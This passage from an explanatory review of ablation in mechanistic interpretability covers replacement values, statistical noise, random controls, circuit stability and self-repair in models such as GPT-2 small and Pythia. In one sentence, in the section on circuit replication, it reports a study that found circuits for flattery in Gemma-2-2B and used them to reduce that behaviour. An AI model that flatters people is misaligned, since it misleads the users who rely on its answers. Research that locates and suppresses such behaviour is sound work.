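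Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter. Replacing them with their averages over other questions had no effect. The activations had a typical magnitude of 2.53 but typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, so the new values were almost the same as the old ones. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on. By Li and Janson's reasoning, almost none of the 27% is due to deletion, because the margin barely changes when the activations are replaced with a constant that carries no information about the individual question.

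The neurons may still contribute to the answer. They could signal something that all the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a letter, and replacement values from other capital questions would preserve that signal. Testing this would require replacement values from a different kind of prompt.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that zero and mean ablation gave much more similar results. For each of six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters, they identified a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks. They ablated each circuit with both methods and measured the loss of accuracy on every task, which gave 180 losses per method. The correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.97. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

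The two preprints' results are compatible, mainly because they selected components differently. Li and Subramani scored each component by the difference between its activations on a normal and an altered prompt, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the activation affects the answer. A nearly constant neuron therefore scores close to zero and is unlikely to be included in the circuit. Yavuz selected neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which depends on the whole activation. For a neuron with the typical values above, zeroing changes the activation by 2.53, about 21 times the change of roughly 0.12 from swapping in its value from another question. Yavuz's method therefore tends to select the neurons for which zeroing and swapping give different results. In a later experiment in Yavuz's preprint, on two-step questions, swapping in values from other questions did about as much damage as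 zeroing.

The size of the components probably also matters. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so part of its output almost always varies with the prompt. The measure of performance also differs. A 27% cut in the margin still leaves the right answer ahead, so accuracy would not have fallen for Yavuz's neurons under either replacement, and the two methods would have appeared to agree.

Highly correlated losses can still differ in size. Li and Subramani also compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of the same size and composition. They expressed the circuit's additional loss of accuracy as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. For one set of neuron circuits in the two Llama 3.2 models, this fraction was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation, so these neurons seemed more necessary under zero ablation.

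### Paths left open

Even a suitable replacement value has to be applied at every token where the component produces output. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values only at the last token of the prompt. The neurons kept their normal values at every earlier token, and attention heads in later layers could carry their effects from there to the answer. Zeroing may therefore understate how much the model relies on these neurons. Swapping their values shows only that they carry little information about the particular question at the last token. They might carry more at earlier tokens, such as the name of the country.

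In the Colosseum example, suppose that head A adds 1.5 in favour of "Rome" at the last token. It also adds information at the "Colosseum" token, which head B later uses to add the other 2.5. If the researcher replaces A's output only at the last token, B's output stays the same and the margin falls to 2.5. If the researcher replaces A's output at every token, B loses the information it uses and the margin falls to 0. B's contribution therefore depends on A, but a researcher who only compared B's output before and after the first replacement would call this redundancy.

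Li and Janson replace a component's output at every position except the first, which holds a padding token. That token is the same for every prompt and comes before all the others, so the component's output there cannot carry information about the prompt.

A path can also stay open within a single token position. A component's output goes to many later components, and some experiments cut only the connection to one of them. In the network diagram that Li and Janson use, each attention head receives three separate copies of every earlier output. Two determine where the head attends, and the third determines what it passes on. Cutting one connection is a good way to trace a route through the network, but any remaining function may depend on another route from the same component. Removing the component is equivalent to cutting all of its outgoing connections.

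### Paths removed by accident

Ablation can also remove too much, making the network seem to retain less function than it could have without the part. In Tian's convolutional networks, the blocks that extend the network's reach also contain some of the normalisation layers that summarise the whole sequence, so deleting the blocks also removes part of the path for the summary. The remaining normalisation layers could also supply the summary, but the remaining weights were trained to use the original arrangement.

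Tian measured the error by comparing ablation with retraining. He deleted the blocks from a trained network and measured the loss of accuracy. He also trained a new network without those blocks from the start. On simulated genomes, where the network labels each position, deleting the blocks lowered accuracy by 0.351 and training without them lowered it by 0.042, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes, the losses were 0.292 and 0.018, a ratio of 16.1.

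Some gap is expected, because a new network can adapt to having fewer blocks. To find out how much of the gap came from the shared path, Tian changed the normalisation and kept the task, data, random seeds and rest of the architecture the same. The figures are averages over three training runs at one difficulty level.

| Normalisation computed over | Cost by ablation | Cost by retraining | Ratio |
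|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no normalisation) | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| The whole sequence, each channel separately | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| The whole sequence, channels in groups | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

Adaptation and compensation together account for a ratio of only 1.1 or 1.2, so most of the larger gap comes from the shared path. The performance drop from ablation is nearly the same in every row. A researcher who saw only that column would conclude that the blocks matter equally in all four networks, but training without them lowers performance about nine times as much in the first two cases as in the last two.

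The same error affects the fraction of function remaining. When Tian deleted only the blocks with the longest reach, 53% of the accuracy above chance remained, compared with 93% after retraining. As he made the task harder, the share remaining fell from 79% to 28% without retraining, but only from 97% to 90% with it. The results after retraining give little evidence that harder tasks depend much more on long-range blocks, although the ablation results alone would suggest that they do.

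Ablation measures how much a particular trained network depends on a part, while retraining measures how much a network of that design needs it. Transformers normally lack this shared path, but where it exists, Tian recommends training another network with the path closed and repeating the ablation to see whether the conclusion changes.

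## How can a small remaining effect be told from noise?

Suppose a researcher has chosen a suitable replacement value, closed every open path, and found that removing head A reduces the margin from 4.0 to 0.1. The remaining 0.1 could be residual function or chance. To tell which, the researcher needs to know how much the result would vary across repeated measurements. These can differ in their prompts, replacement inputs, tokens, arithmetic, or the trained network itself.

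### Prompts and replacement inputs

The researcher runs the ablation on n prompts and calculates s, the standard deviation of the results. The standard error, s/√n, estimates how far their average is likely to be from the average over all such prompts. Suppose the average effect is 0.1 logits and s is 1.2. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.12, which is larger than the effect. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, runs from −0.14 to 0.34, which includes zero. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.024 and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

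A researcher can calculate in advance how many prompts a study needs to detect a small effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a preprint on language models that grade other models' answers, uses the standard rule that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 1.2, that is an effect of 0.34 for 100 prompts and 0.07 for 2,500. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes (2.8 × 1.2 / 0.1)², or about 1,130 prompts.

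If the researcher is measuring the loss from ablation, s should be the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, so that variation in the intact margins cancels out. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but 2,500 sentences built from five templates contain less information than 2,500 unrelated ones. One remedy is a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. Here, the researcher draws whole templates instead of single prompts.

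With resample ablation, the result also depends on which replacement the researcher happens to draw. If each prompt gets k replacements, then

variance of the average = (s_p² + s_r²/k) / n

where s_p is the standard deviation between prompts and s_r is the standard deviation between replacements on the same prompt. From their 15 replacements per ablation, McGrath and colleagues concluded that the method needs a reasonably large sample. If s_r were 1.5, the error from this source on a single prompt would be 1.5 with one replacement and 0.39 with 15. More replacements do nothing about s_p, so new prompts are often a better use of computing time.

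Components being compared should all be tested with the same replacements. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt three replacement inputs and used the same three for every circuit they compared, so no circuit could do better because it happened to get more favorable replacements.

### Tokens and rounding

Rushing and Nanda averaged results for each head in Pythia-1B over 1 million tokens of ordinary text, enough to make the standard error tiny. But when they plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, self-repair varied enormously from token to token. One head had significant direct effects, but these had no clear relationship to the change in the logit after ablation. Using more tokens makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between tokens. A head that helps on half the tokens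 and does equal harm on the rest would have an average near zero, so the standard deviation is worth reporting alongside the standard error.

Rounding also adds noise, because many researchers run models in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, the values it can store are 0.125 apart, so it can't represent a change of 0.1 in a logit of 20. To measure this error in his experiments on two-step questions, Yavuz repeated 30 interventions per question with a different batch size and without cached computations, neither of which should affect the answer. The largest discrepancy was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model.

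Yavuz treated this as a noise floor and counted an interaction between neurons only if it was at least three times as large. In the noisiest model, an interaction of 1.4 logits would not have counted. For the experiment on capital cities, he switched to the more precise float32 because bfloat16 was too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons. Averaging over prompts reduces random rounding errors, but not errors that consistently go in one direction.

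### Training seeds

All of these estimates concern one trained network. A claim about a network design requires testing several networks of that design, each trained from a different random starting point, or seed. The sample size is then the number of networks, regardless of how many prompts each one is given. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of training, points out that most circuit analysis examines a single model.

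In the preprint *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs, with 50 seeds for most designs and five for GPT-2 small. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another network that had the most similar attention pattern, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important than others in their layer, so the variation cannot be attributed only to heads that do nothing.

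Similar attention patterns don't guarantee similar ablation effects, but changing the seed can change which layer performs a function. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), another preprint on small models, reports that one seed reached comparable accuracy with specialised attention in layer 0 instead of layer 1. A researcher who removed layer 1's attention from that network, expecting to abolish the function, would probably find much of it intact even though no compensation had occurred.

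### What a non-significant result leaves open

On 100 prompts, a real loss of 0.1 would be statistically significant only about 13% of the time. A non-significant loss therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. The component may also have opposite effects on different prompts, or later components may make up for its removal.

A metric also cannot show a loss if the score is already at its minimum. In an experiment in the preprint *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), GPT-2 small answered none of 200 addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The bootstrap interval ran from 0% to 0% because every resample contained only wrong answers, so its zero width is not evidence of a precise measurement.

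Huang also found an error that using more prompts would not correct. Existing code for removing a head intervened after GPT-2 had mixed the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so it deleted a slice of the mixture instead of one head's contribution. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the effects of removing the heads properly, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

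A non-significant remainder is weak evidence that removal was complete. With a standard error of 0.12, a researcher could easily miss a real remainder of 0.2. Even a margin of exactly zero does not prove that no information got through. The replacement might leak information that raises the margin in favour of "Rome" by 0.5, while disrupting later components enough to lower it by 0.5. A larger sample would not reveal the leak, because the two effects would still cancel out.

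### Showing that an effect is negligible

To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers must first decide the smallest effect that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing and justifying this threshold before seeing the data. In an equivalence test, the researcher then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true effect is positive and at least this large, and that it is negative and at least this large. The researcher can reject both at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between the positive and negative limits.

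Suppose the researcher decides that 0.2 logits, or 5% of the intact margin, is the smallest remainder of interest. The table uses the same standard deviation of 1.2.

| Prompts | Remaining margin | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −0.14 to 0.34 | −0.10 to 0.30 | Inconclusive |
| 2,500 | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.04 | Negligible, and not distinguishable from zero |
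| 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.14 | Real but negligible |
| 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.34 | Large enough to matter |

The third row is common in large experiments. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a preprint on what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many trials, even an effect far too small to matter will differ significantly from zero. The preprint therefore gives the tightest limits that the data support. For the 0.1 in the table, those limits would be 0.30 with 100 prompts and 0.14 with 2,500.

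This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but a limit calculated from the data only rules out effects larger than that limit. Researchers still have to judge whether smaller effects matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* makes this distinction and treats a result as inconclusive if its limit is larger than any threshold a researcher could reasonably defend.

### Random controls

A loss that clearly differs from zero may still show only that removing any components does damage. The usual control is to remove other components in the same way. Matching their number accounts for the general loss of capacity. Their type also matters because an MLP block is much larger than an attention head. In some of Li and Subramani's circuits for Llama-3.2-3B, 41% of the components were MLP blocks, compared with about 4% in the whole model, so a random set chosen without regard to type would have consisted almost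 entirely of heads.

Comparing the chosen heads with others from the same layers shows whether any removal at that depth would do similar damage. Huang picked the five heads in GPT-2 small with the largest effects on the copying task, four of them in the first two layers. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for heads drawn from the whole model and 0.051 for those from the same layers, so depth explains little of the effect.

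The size of the disturbance is the length of c′ − c, where c′ is the replacement and c is the normal output. Zeroing a neuron that is already close to zero changes almost nothing, so it is a weak control. Yavuz therefore also zeroed neurons with high activations but low estimated effects. Even a control matched in all these ways doesn't show that a component carries information about the particular prompt. Testing that requires replacement values from other inputs.

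The number of random draws also matters. If k of B random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). None of Huang's 1,000 draws did, so p was about 0.001. With one draw, p cannot be below 0.5. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that eight additional draws gave nearly the same result in OLMo 1B, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. In Pythia 1B, the result depended much more on which heads were drawn.

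Huang also used addition to test whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying. Removing them damaged copying by 0.139 more than addition, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). This gives little support for specificity, but without a smallest effect of interest it doesn't show that the heads are general-purpose either.

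### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, and a researcher measures each on 100 prompts with a standard error of 0.12. About seven heads will appear significant at the 5% level, and the largest measured loss will typically be around 0.3, although the expected effect of that head on new prompts is 0. Selecting heads and estimating their effects on the same prompts also inflates real effects, because the selection favours heads whose errors happened to be positive.

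Selecting heads by their measured losses biases the estimate of how much function remains. The estimate is too low when researchers pick the heads with the largest losses, and too high when they pick heads with surprisingly small losses as examples of self-repair.

The solution is to select components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Huang used 100 prompts for each step, and the heads ranked almost identically on both sets, with a correlation of 0.974. Li and Subramani found their circuits on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 others. Geng and colleagues used separate prompts to find, score and test circuits.

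Rushing and Nanda kept the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. They calculated those effects from the intact run, so a lucky replacement could not inflate them. But their average describes only those tokens. Other components often favour the same answer there, and Rushing and Nanda expect the change in the final normalisation to contribute more to self-repair when that happens. If a researcher instead selected tokens by their measured loss under ablation, lucky replacements would inflate the result, and the researcher would need to measure the loss again with new replacements.

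### Testing whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for circuits and applied them to six published examples. Two were synthetic circuits hard-coded into transformers. The other four came from trained models, and their tasks are choosing between two names, comparing years, repeating earlier text (induction) and completing Python documentation.

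| Test | What an ideal circuit should satisfy | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full model on 40 to 60% of prompts | Both synthetic circuits |
| Independence | After removal of the circuit, the score has no statistical relationship to the full model's score | Both synthetic circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing any connection does more damage than removing an irrelevant one | Both synthetic circuits, induction, documentation |

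The independence test is the most relevant to residual function. For the names and years circuits, the model's performance after removal was still related to its intact performance, so removal had not eliminated everything relevant to the task.

Passing is harder to interpret. The first two tests start from the hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes unless the data show a significant departure from that. A poor circuit could therefore pass if it is tested on few prompts, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test can also be too strict, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored slightly lower than the model on every prompt would fail.

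Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass at the 5% significance level, a circuit must beat at least 96 of them, which is enough evidence that it beats at least 90% of all such random circuits. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did significantly more damage than removing random connections from outside that circuit. But the documentation circuit no longer passed when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, so whether a circuit seems necessary can depend on where the random control comes from.

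### Do circuits replicate?

A researcher may find different circuits on different sets of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation for edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection between components. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the normal and the altered prompt. With either method, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.

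One study first patched every connection in GPT-2 small individually, which gives exact scores. A connection's score varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise of its own. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 3% of the mean. But a small error can still change which connections are included in the circuit when many score close to the cut-off.

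Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. It was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

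That standard is hard for very small circuits to meet. If one of a circuit's seven connections is replaced, the index falls to 0.75. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits for the names task had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Some of the instability therefore comes from circuits that did not reproduce the behaviour.

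In the preprint *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that part of the variation is avoidable. Their method weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

Changing the sentence template caused a more serious problem. On a task that matches verbs to singular or plural nouns, the circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small fell into two groups with almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues had found paraphrasing relatively harmless, but they did not paraphrase the prompts for this task. They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates.

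Other 2026 preprints report more stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the search with three seeds and different subsets of the data, and the Jaccard index was between 0.8 and 1.0. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average of 0.973 over 40 runs on an image classifier. Both varied the seed for the circuit search and kept the trained network fixed.

A circuit's effect can also be stable when its membership is not. With two samples of data for Gemma-2-2B, *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits for flattery with a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but interventions based on them reduced the behaviour by nearly the same amount, 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.003. For residual function, finding the circuit, removing it and measuring what remains on each bootstrap sample is therefore a more useful check than comparing membership alone. If the remainder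 varies widely, some versions of the circuit probably leave out connections that the behaviour depends on, and the apparent residual function may be due to incomplete removal.

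## How do other components make up for a removed one?

Once a researcher has ruled out noise and incomplete removal, any behaviour that remains must come from redundancy, self-repair or both. The best-understood case is GPT-2 small choosing between two names, a task in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues found backup heads in 2022. In later measurements on the same task, backup heads accounted for only about half of the compensation.

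### Name movers and their backups

Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In the earlier example, "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the right answer is the name that appears only once. Some heads in earlier layers detect that "John" appears twice. Others carry this information to the last token, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The three name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The eight backup heads are in layers 9 to 11.

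Gong and colleagues measured this compensation on four samples of 96 prompts. They zeroed the name mover heads and compared every head's direct effect before and after.

| Contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
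| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

"Everything else" is the part of the margin that the heads don't account for, such as the contribution of the MLP blocks. If no other component had responded, removing the name movers would have reduced the margin almost to zero. It fell by only 0.284, so the responses made up for 89% of the loss. The backup heads supplied only half of this recovery, and the other 133 heads supplied slightly more than the backups, according to figures from Gong and colleagues, who nevertheless attribute the recovery to the backups.

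Head 6 in layer 10 is a typical backup. Removing the name movers raised its direct effect from 0.07 to 0.21. In the intact network, 29% of its attention at the last token goes to the correct name. The eight backups average 19%, compared with 3% for other heads. So the backups already attend to the correct name before anything is removed, but they add little to its logit.

The freezing test described earlier shows that the backups' response is functional. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their intact outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. (The backups' contribution in the intact network also happens to be 0.57, but the two figures measure different things.)

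This loss is smaller than the 1.113 that the backups had gained, probably because the other heads can still respond to the freezing. Gong and colleagues warn against treating the loss as a share of the total repair. Their controls also leave some doubt about how special the backups are. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, but the standard deviation across the four samples was 0.37, so freezing some random sets probably caused about as much loss as freezing the backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score caused a loss of 1.36, although none was a known backup. Freezing another set caused a loss of 1.62. That set repeatedly included head 7 in layer 10, which works against the correct name in the intact network.

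### Suppression that stops

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what that head does. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the prompt, in this case a second "love".
2. The head attends back to the first "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

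On ordinary text, this improves the model's predictions on average, although the head hurts them almost as often as it helps. On the IOI task, the head works against the right answer, "Mary". The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the text, so the head attends to it and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" much less strongly before this head acts. The head then attends to "Mary" less and lowers its logit less, which makes up for part of the effect of removing them.

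McDougall and colleagues checked the mechanism against the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 96%, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other token. They then deleted everything the head does on ordinary text except these steps. The head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence.

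To connect this to self-repair, they removed the name movers and compared the direct effect of every later head before (x) and after (y):

share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

Head 7 in layer 10 and a similar one, head 10 in layer 11, together accounted for 39% of the total. McDougall and colleagues also replaced only the input these two heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts that used other names. The heads then attended almost equally to the correct name and the repeated one, with a difference of 0.08 for the first head and 0.0006 for the second. The two heads' preference for the correct name therefore comes almost entirely from the name movers' output.

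These results help explain why so much of the recovery in Gong and colleagues' table came from outside the backups. The heads there recovered 2.278 in total, and 39% of that is about 0.89, or roughly three quarters of the 1.165 that came from the other 133 heads. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and may have removed the heads differently.

Copy suppression can also hide the importance of the suppressing heads themselves. If a researcher removes head 7 in layer 10, the prediction it would have lowered is still in the signal that reaches layer 11, where head 10 suppresses it more than usual. McDougall and colleagues found that this response explains up to half of the effect head 7 has through later components.

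### What triggers the backup heads

When a name mover copies "Mary", its output makes the suppressing heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less. Without the name movers, the suppressing heads attend less to the name and lower its logit less, while the backup heads attend more to it and raise its logit more. Both changes increase the margin, but only the backup heads do more of what the name movers did.

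McDougall and colleagues inferred this from the weights. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, they multiplied the matrices that determine what the name mover adds to the residual stream by those that determine where the later head attends. Using the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, they ranked the names by how strongly the later head would attend to each after the name mover had copied one of them. The copied name ranked near the top for suppressing heads and near the bottom for backup heads.

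The weights don't show exactly what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed from the signal only the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", which is how the prediction appears in the residual stream. Most backup heads hardly changed. Something else in the name movers' output must normally keep them less active, but the researchers could not identify it. Even the suppressing heads depend only partly on the predicted name's direction.

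The backup heads also appear able to perform the name movers' computation themselves. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. On more general text, they sometimes copy names without any intervention. "Backup" therefore describes their role on this task and doesn't imply that they have no other use.

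### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters, and IOI is a narrow task. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts built from subjects and relations such as "Honus Wagner" and "professionally plays the sport of". They removed one whole attention layer or one MLP block at a time and measured the logit of the model's top prediction.

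In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the attention heads of layer 18. The attention heads of layer 20 then added much more to the logit of the top prediction than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP blocks, which lowered this logit in the intact network, lowered it less after the removal. McGrath and colleagues call the response of the attention heads the Hydra effect and that of the MLP blocks a reduction in erasure.

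Both responses offset the loss, so a single measure of compensation adds them together. Suppose an attention layer contributes 5.0 to a logit, a later attention layer contributes 1.0, and a later MLP block contributes −2.0, for a total of 4.0. After researchers remove the first layer, the later attention layer might contribute 2.0 and the MLP block −0.5, for a total of 1.5. The logit has fallen by 2.5 instead of 5.0. Of the 2.5 recovered, 1.0 came from the later attention layer's larger contribution and 1.5 from the MLP block's weaker erasure.

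At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. This percentage comes from the fitted line described earlier. The line's slope was below 1 for every layer after layer 13, so removal still caused a net loss on average.

The paper's figure of 92% for layer 23 is the share of the variance in compensation that the fitted line explains, so compensation there was highly predictable from one prompt to the next. The figure is not the share of the lost logit that the network restored. If compensation were exactly 30% of the direct effect on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance even though most of the loss would remain.

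At the layer where the study found the most predictable compensation, almost all of it came from MLP blocks that erased less, and other attention heads took over very little. Growth in later attention played a considerably larger part when the researchers removed earlier layers, but the balance had shifted towards the MLP blocks by layer 22.

McGrath and colleagues did not freeze or remove the layers that responded to the ablation. They acknowledge that without multiple ablations they can't tell whether layer 20 only restored the logit or also replaced information that later layers would have used. They also removed whole attention layers, which is very coarse because a layer's heads may have many unrelated functions.

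### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether the effect depends on removing whole layers or on using selected prompts. They removed single heads while models predicted text from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. They tested models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair.

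The repair was incomplete, so removing a head usually still caused a small but noticeable loss. The amount of repair varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Results were noisy even when only a single head was removed, although Rushing and Nanda had thought the noise in McGrath and colleagues' results might come from removing a whole layer, which is a drastic change. They conclude that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% repair for every late head, fits the data.

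Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair even when they removed attention heads in the last layer of Pythia models, which suggests a cause outside the heads and MLP blocks. The attention heads and the MLP block of each Pythia layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after a head in the last layer.

### How normalisation offsets a loss

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor s, which is proportional to the stream's length. Let r be the stream before this step and u the unembedding's vector for the correct token. Leaving out constants,

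logit = r · u / s

Removing a head in the last layer changes the stream by Δh and the factor from s to s′. The new logit is

logit′ = (r + Δh) · u / s′

The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original factor, is ΔDE = Δh · u / s. Multiplying and dividing the new logit by s therefore gives

logit′ = (s/s′) · (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit gives the equation that Rushing and Nanda derive:

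Δlogit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · ΔDE

If the removal makes the stream shorter, s′ is smaller than s, so the ratio s/s′ is above 1 and the normalisation enlarges everything that is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so the normalisation offsets 58% of the direct loss without any component responding. A 2% change has this large an effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is 30 times the head's contribution.

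With a ratio of about 1.034, the logit would stay the same, and with a larger ratio it would rise. Zeroing a single head in the last layer of Pythia-160M can shorten the stream by around 5%, which in the example would raise the logit from 15 to 14.5/0.95, or about 15.3. Rushing and Nanda observed that zeroing a helpful head sometimes increased the correct token's logit.

The size of the offset also depends on the metric. The same equation holds with the margin in place of the logit. If the intact margin is 4.0 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, a ratio of 1.02 gives a new margin of 1.02 × 3.5 = 3.57. The margin has fallen by 0.43 instead of 0.5, so the normalisation has offset only 14% of the loss, compared with 58% for the logit. A study that reports single logits will therefore tend to find more of this kind of self-repair than one that reports margins.

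Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, though it could lengthen it, because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions, especially on tokens where several of them promote the same answer. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream became shorter on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, on 99% when they used its mean, and on all of them when they used zeros. They suggest holding the normalisation fixed during an ablation, or at least not using zeros.

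Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers and models, normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They also describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If total self-repair were 60% of a head's direct effect, an offset of 30% of the direct effect would be half of the self-repair. The estimate relies on the clipped percentages described earlier, and they advise treating it as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement.

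Normalisation doesn't explain most of the importance that backup heads in GPT-2 small gain after a removal. Gong and colleagues repeated their removals while holding the scale of every normalisation step at its value in the intact model. The backup heads still gained about 81% as much importance as when the scale could change.

### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also looked at which MLP neurons reduce their erasure. In each of four models, they removed a head with a large average direct effect and measured how much each neuron in the last MLP block changed its direct effect on the correct token. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so they could divide its response among the neurons exactly.

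A few neurons often accounted for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In the smaller models, the most responsive neurons typically had a negative effect on the correct token in the intact run and a less negative one after the removal, as expected from reduced erasure. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive neuron showed this pattern on average.

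These neurons can be hard to detect from the behaviour of the whole block. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which the last MLP block repaired the most. In the intact run, the whole block nearly always favoured the correct token, even though the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually worked against that token. Measuring only the block's total would therefore show its support for the correct token increasing after the removal, but not the neuron's earlier opposition.

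The neurons that respond vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens. Picking the top neurons separately for each token also exaggerates their importance, for the same reason that choosing and measuring heads on the same data exaggerates theirs. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the block change by small amounts that partly cancel out. The largest positive changes can therefore add up to more than the total repair, so a short list of neurons doesn't fully account for it.

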